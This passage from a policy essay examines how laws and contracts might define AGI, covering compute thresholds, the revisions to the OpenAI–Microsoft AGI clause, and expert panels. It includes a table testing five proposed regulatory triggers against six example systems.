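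This approach handles some problems that defeat a test of models or products. A frontier developer is still covered if it keeps its best model for internal use or distils a large model into a small one. A change in training methods doesn't immediately make the threshold obsolete, and accountants can audit spending more reliably than anyone can measure generality. The call-centre operator and the car dealer would usually fall outside the rules because they buy their models from someone else.

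A small company with an efficient method, or a group starting from a frontier model with public parameters, could build something dangerous while spending far less than the threshold. A large company might also exceed the spending threshold while working only on self-driving cars, so the law would need some way to exclude it, which raises a smaller version of the question about generality.

More fundamentally, choosing which companies to regulate doesn't settle what they may not build. A legislature can require them to run tests, report incidents and guard model parameters without defining AGI, but it needs a definition to ban them from building it. It could instead forbid them to train anything beyond a certain size, but that would be a compute cap again, applied to fewer people.

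### Leaving the decision to experts

The remaining option is to appoint people to decide instead of relying on a written test. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this in a contract. Their attempt is an unusually good case study because billions of dollars depended on the meaning of "AGI" and both companies could afford excellent lawyers.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Its agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology, except AGI, and left OpenAI's board, which had a strong interest in the answer, to decide when the company had reached AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is much easier to audit than intelligence, but it's a strange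 way to measure intelligence. This definition might include a very good advertising system but exclude a superhuman scientist that nobody had yet put to commercial use.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not specify a test for the panel to apply. The companies also made the panel's verdict less important by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

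They removed most of what was left in April 2026. Under the revised terms, OpenAI's payments are capped and run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. The payments therefore did not depend on whether Nvidia's chief executive was right when he declared in September that AGI had arrived with Astra.

The companies relied first on one party's judgement, then on a proxy, then on a panel, and finally on dates and sums of money that required no definition of AGI. This is decent evidence that sophisticated parties found the definition too uncertain to let much money depend on it, although they had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's restructuring. A legislature can't use dates and sums in the same way, because a dangerous system doesn't become safe to build on a particular date.

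Unlike the panel in the contract, a public panel would also need to decide repeatedly, give reasons, and hear appeals. Its members would need access to models whose developers employ many of the leading experts. If the panel published its reasons, its decisions would gradually build up the examples that a standard needs. For the first few years, though, developers would have to guess the views of a handful of people, which is acceptable when they are applying for a licence but much less so when they face prison.

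### Five triggers and six systems

S. 5493, MIRI's draft treaty and Aguirre's proposal are meant to stop the systems they cover, while S. 2938 and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model lead only to testing or other duties.

The answers assume that the chatbot and the call-centre agent run on the model from the earlier compute example, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and that the household robot runs on a fine-tuned version of it. They assume that the frontier model took more than 10^26 operations, and the protein-structure model and chess engine fewer than 10^22 each. They also assume that all six systems are on the market and were trained after the rule took effect.

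| System | Sanders–Casar (S. 5493) | S. 2938 | EU definition | MIRI cap | Aguirre's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot | Undetermined | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Call-centre agent | Undetermined | Not caught | Caught, through its model | Caught, through its model | Not caught |
| Household robot | Undetermined | Not caught | Undetermined | Undetermined | Not caught |
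| Protein-structure model | Undetermined | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Chess engine | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| 2026 frontier model | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Undetermined |

S. 5493 covers the frontier model even if a court reads "automate" narrowly, because the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold for the pause. The chatbot is below that threshold, so its status depends on whether it displays a precursor trait, such as giving real help to someone designing a weapon. For the call-centre agent, a court would also have to decide whether a model "displays" an ability that a filter blocks.

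The robot's status is uncertain because, according to Stan, the bill's summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, and a robot that keeps learning new chores in the home arguably does that. Under the EU definition, its status depends on whether a model that now produces movements still counts as the general-purpose model it came from. The robot needs a model above the cap in MIRI's draft, so it would be legal only if the treaty's director granted an exemption. Aguirre's one uncertain verdict comes from the frontier model's autonomy, which depends on the harness.

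TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January. The bill's drafters could settle several of the doubtful cases without a better definition of intelligence. They could state whether "displays" includes abilities that a filter blocks, count self-modification only when it weakens human control, and measure help with weapons against what a person could already do with existing tools.
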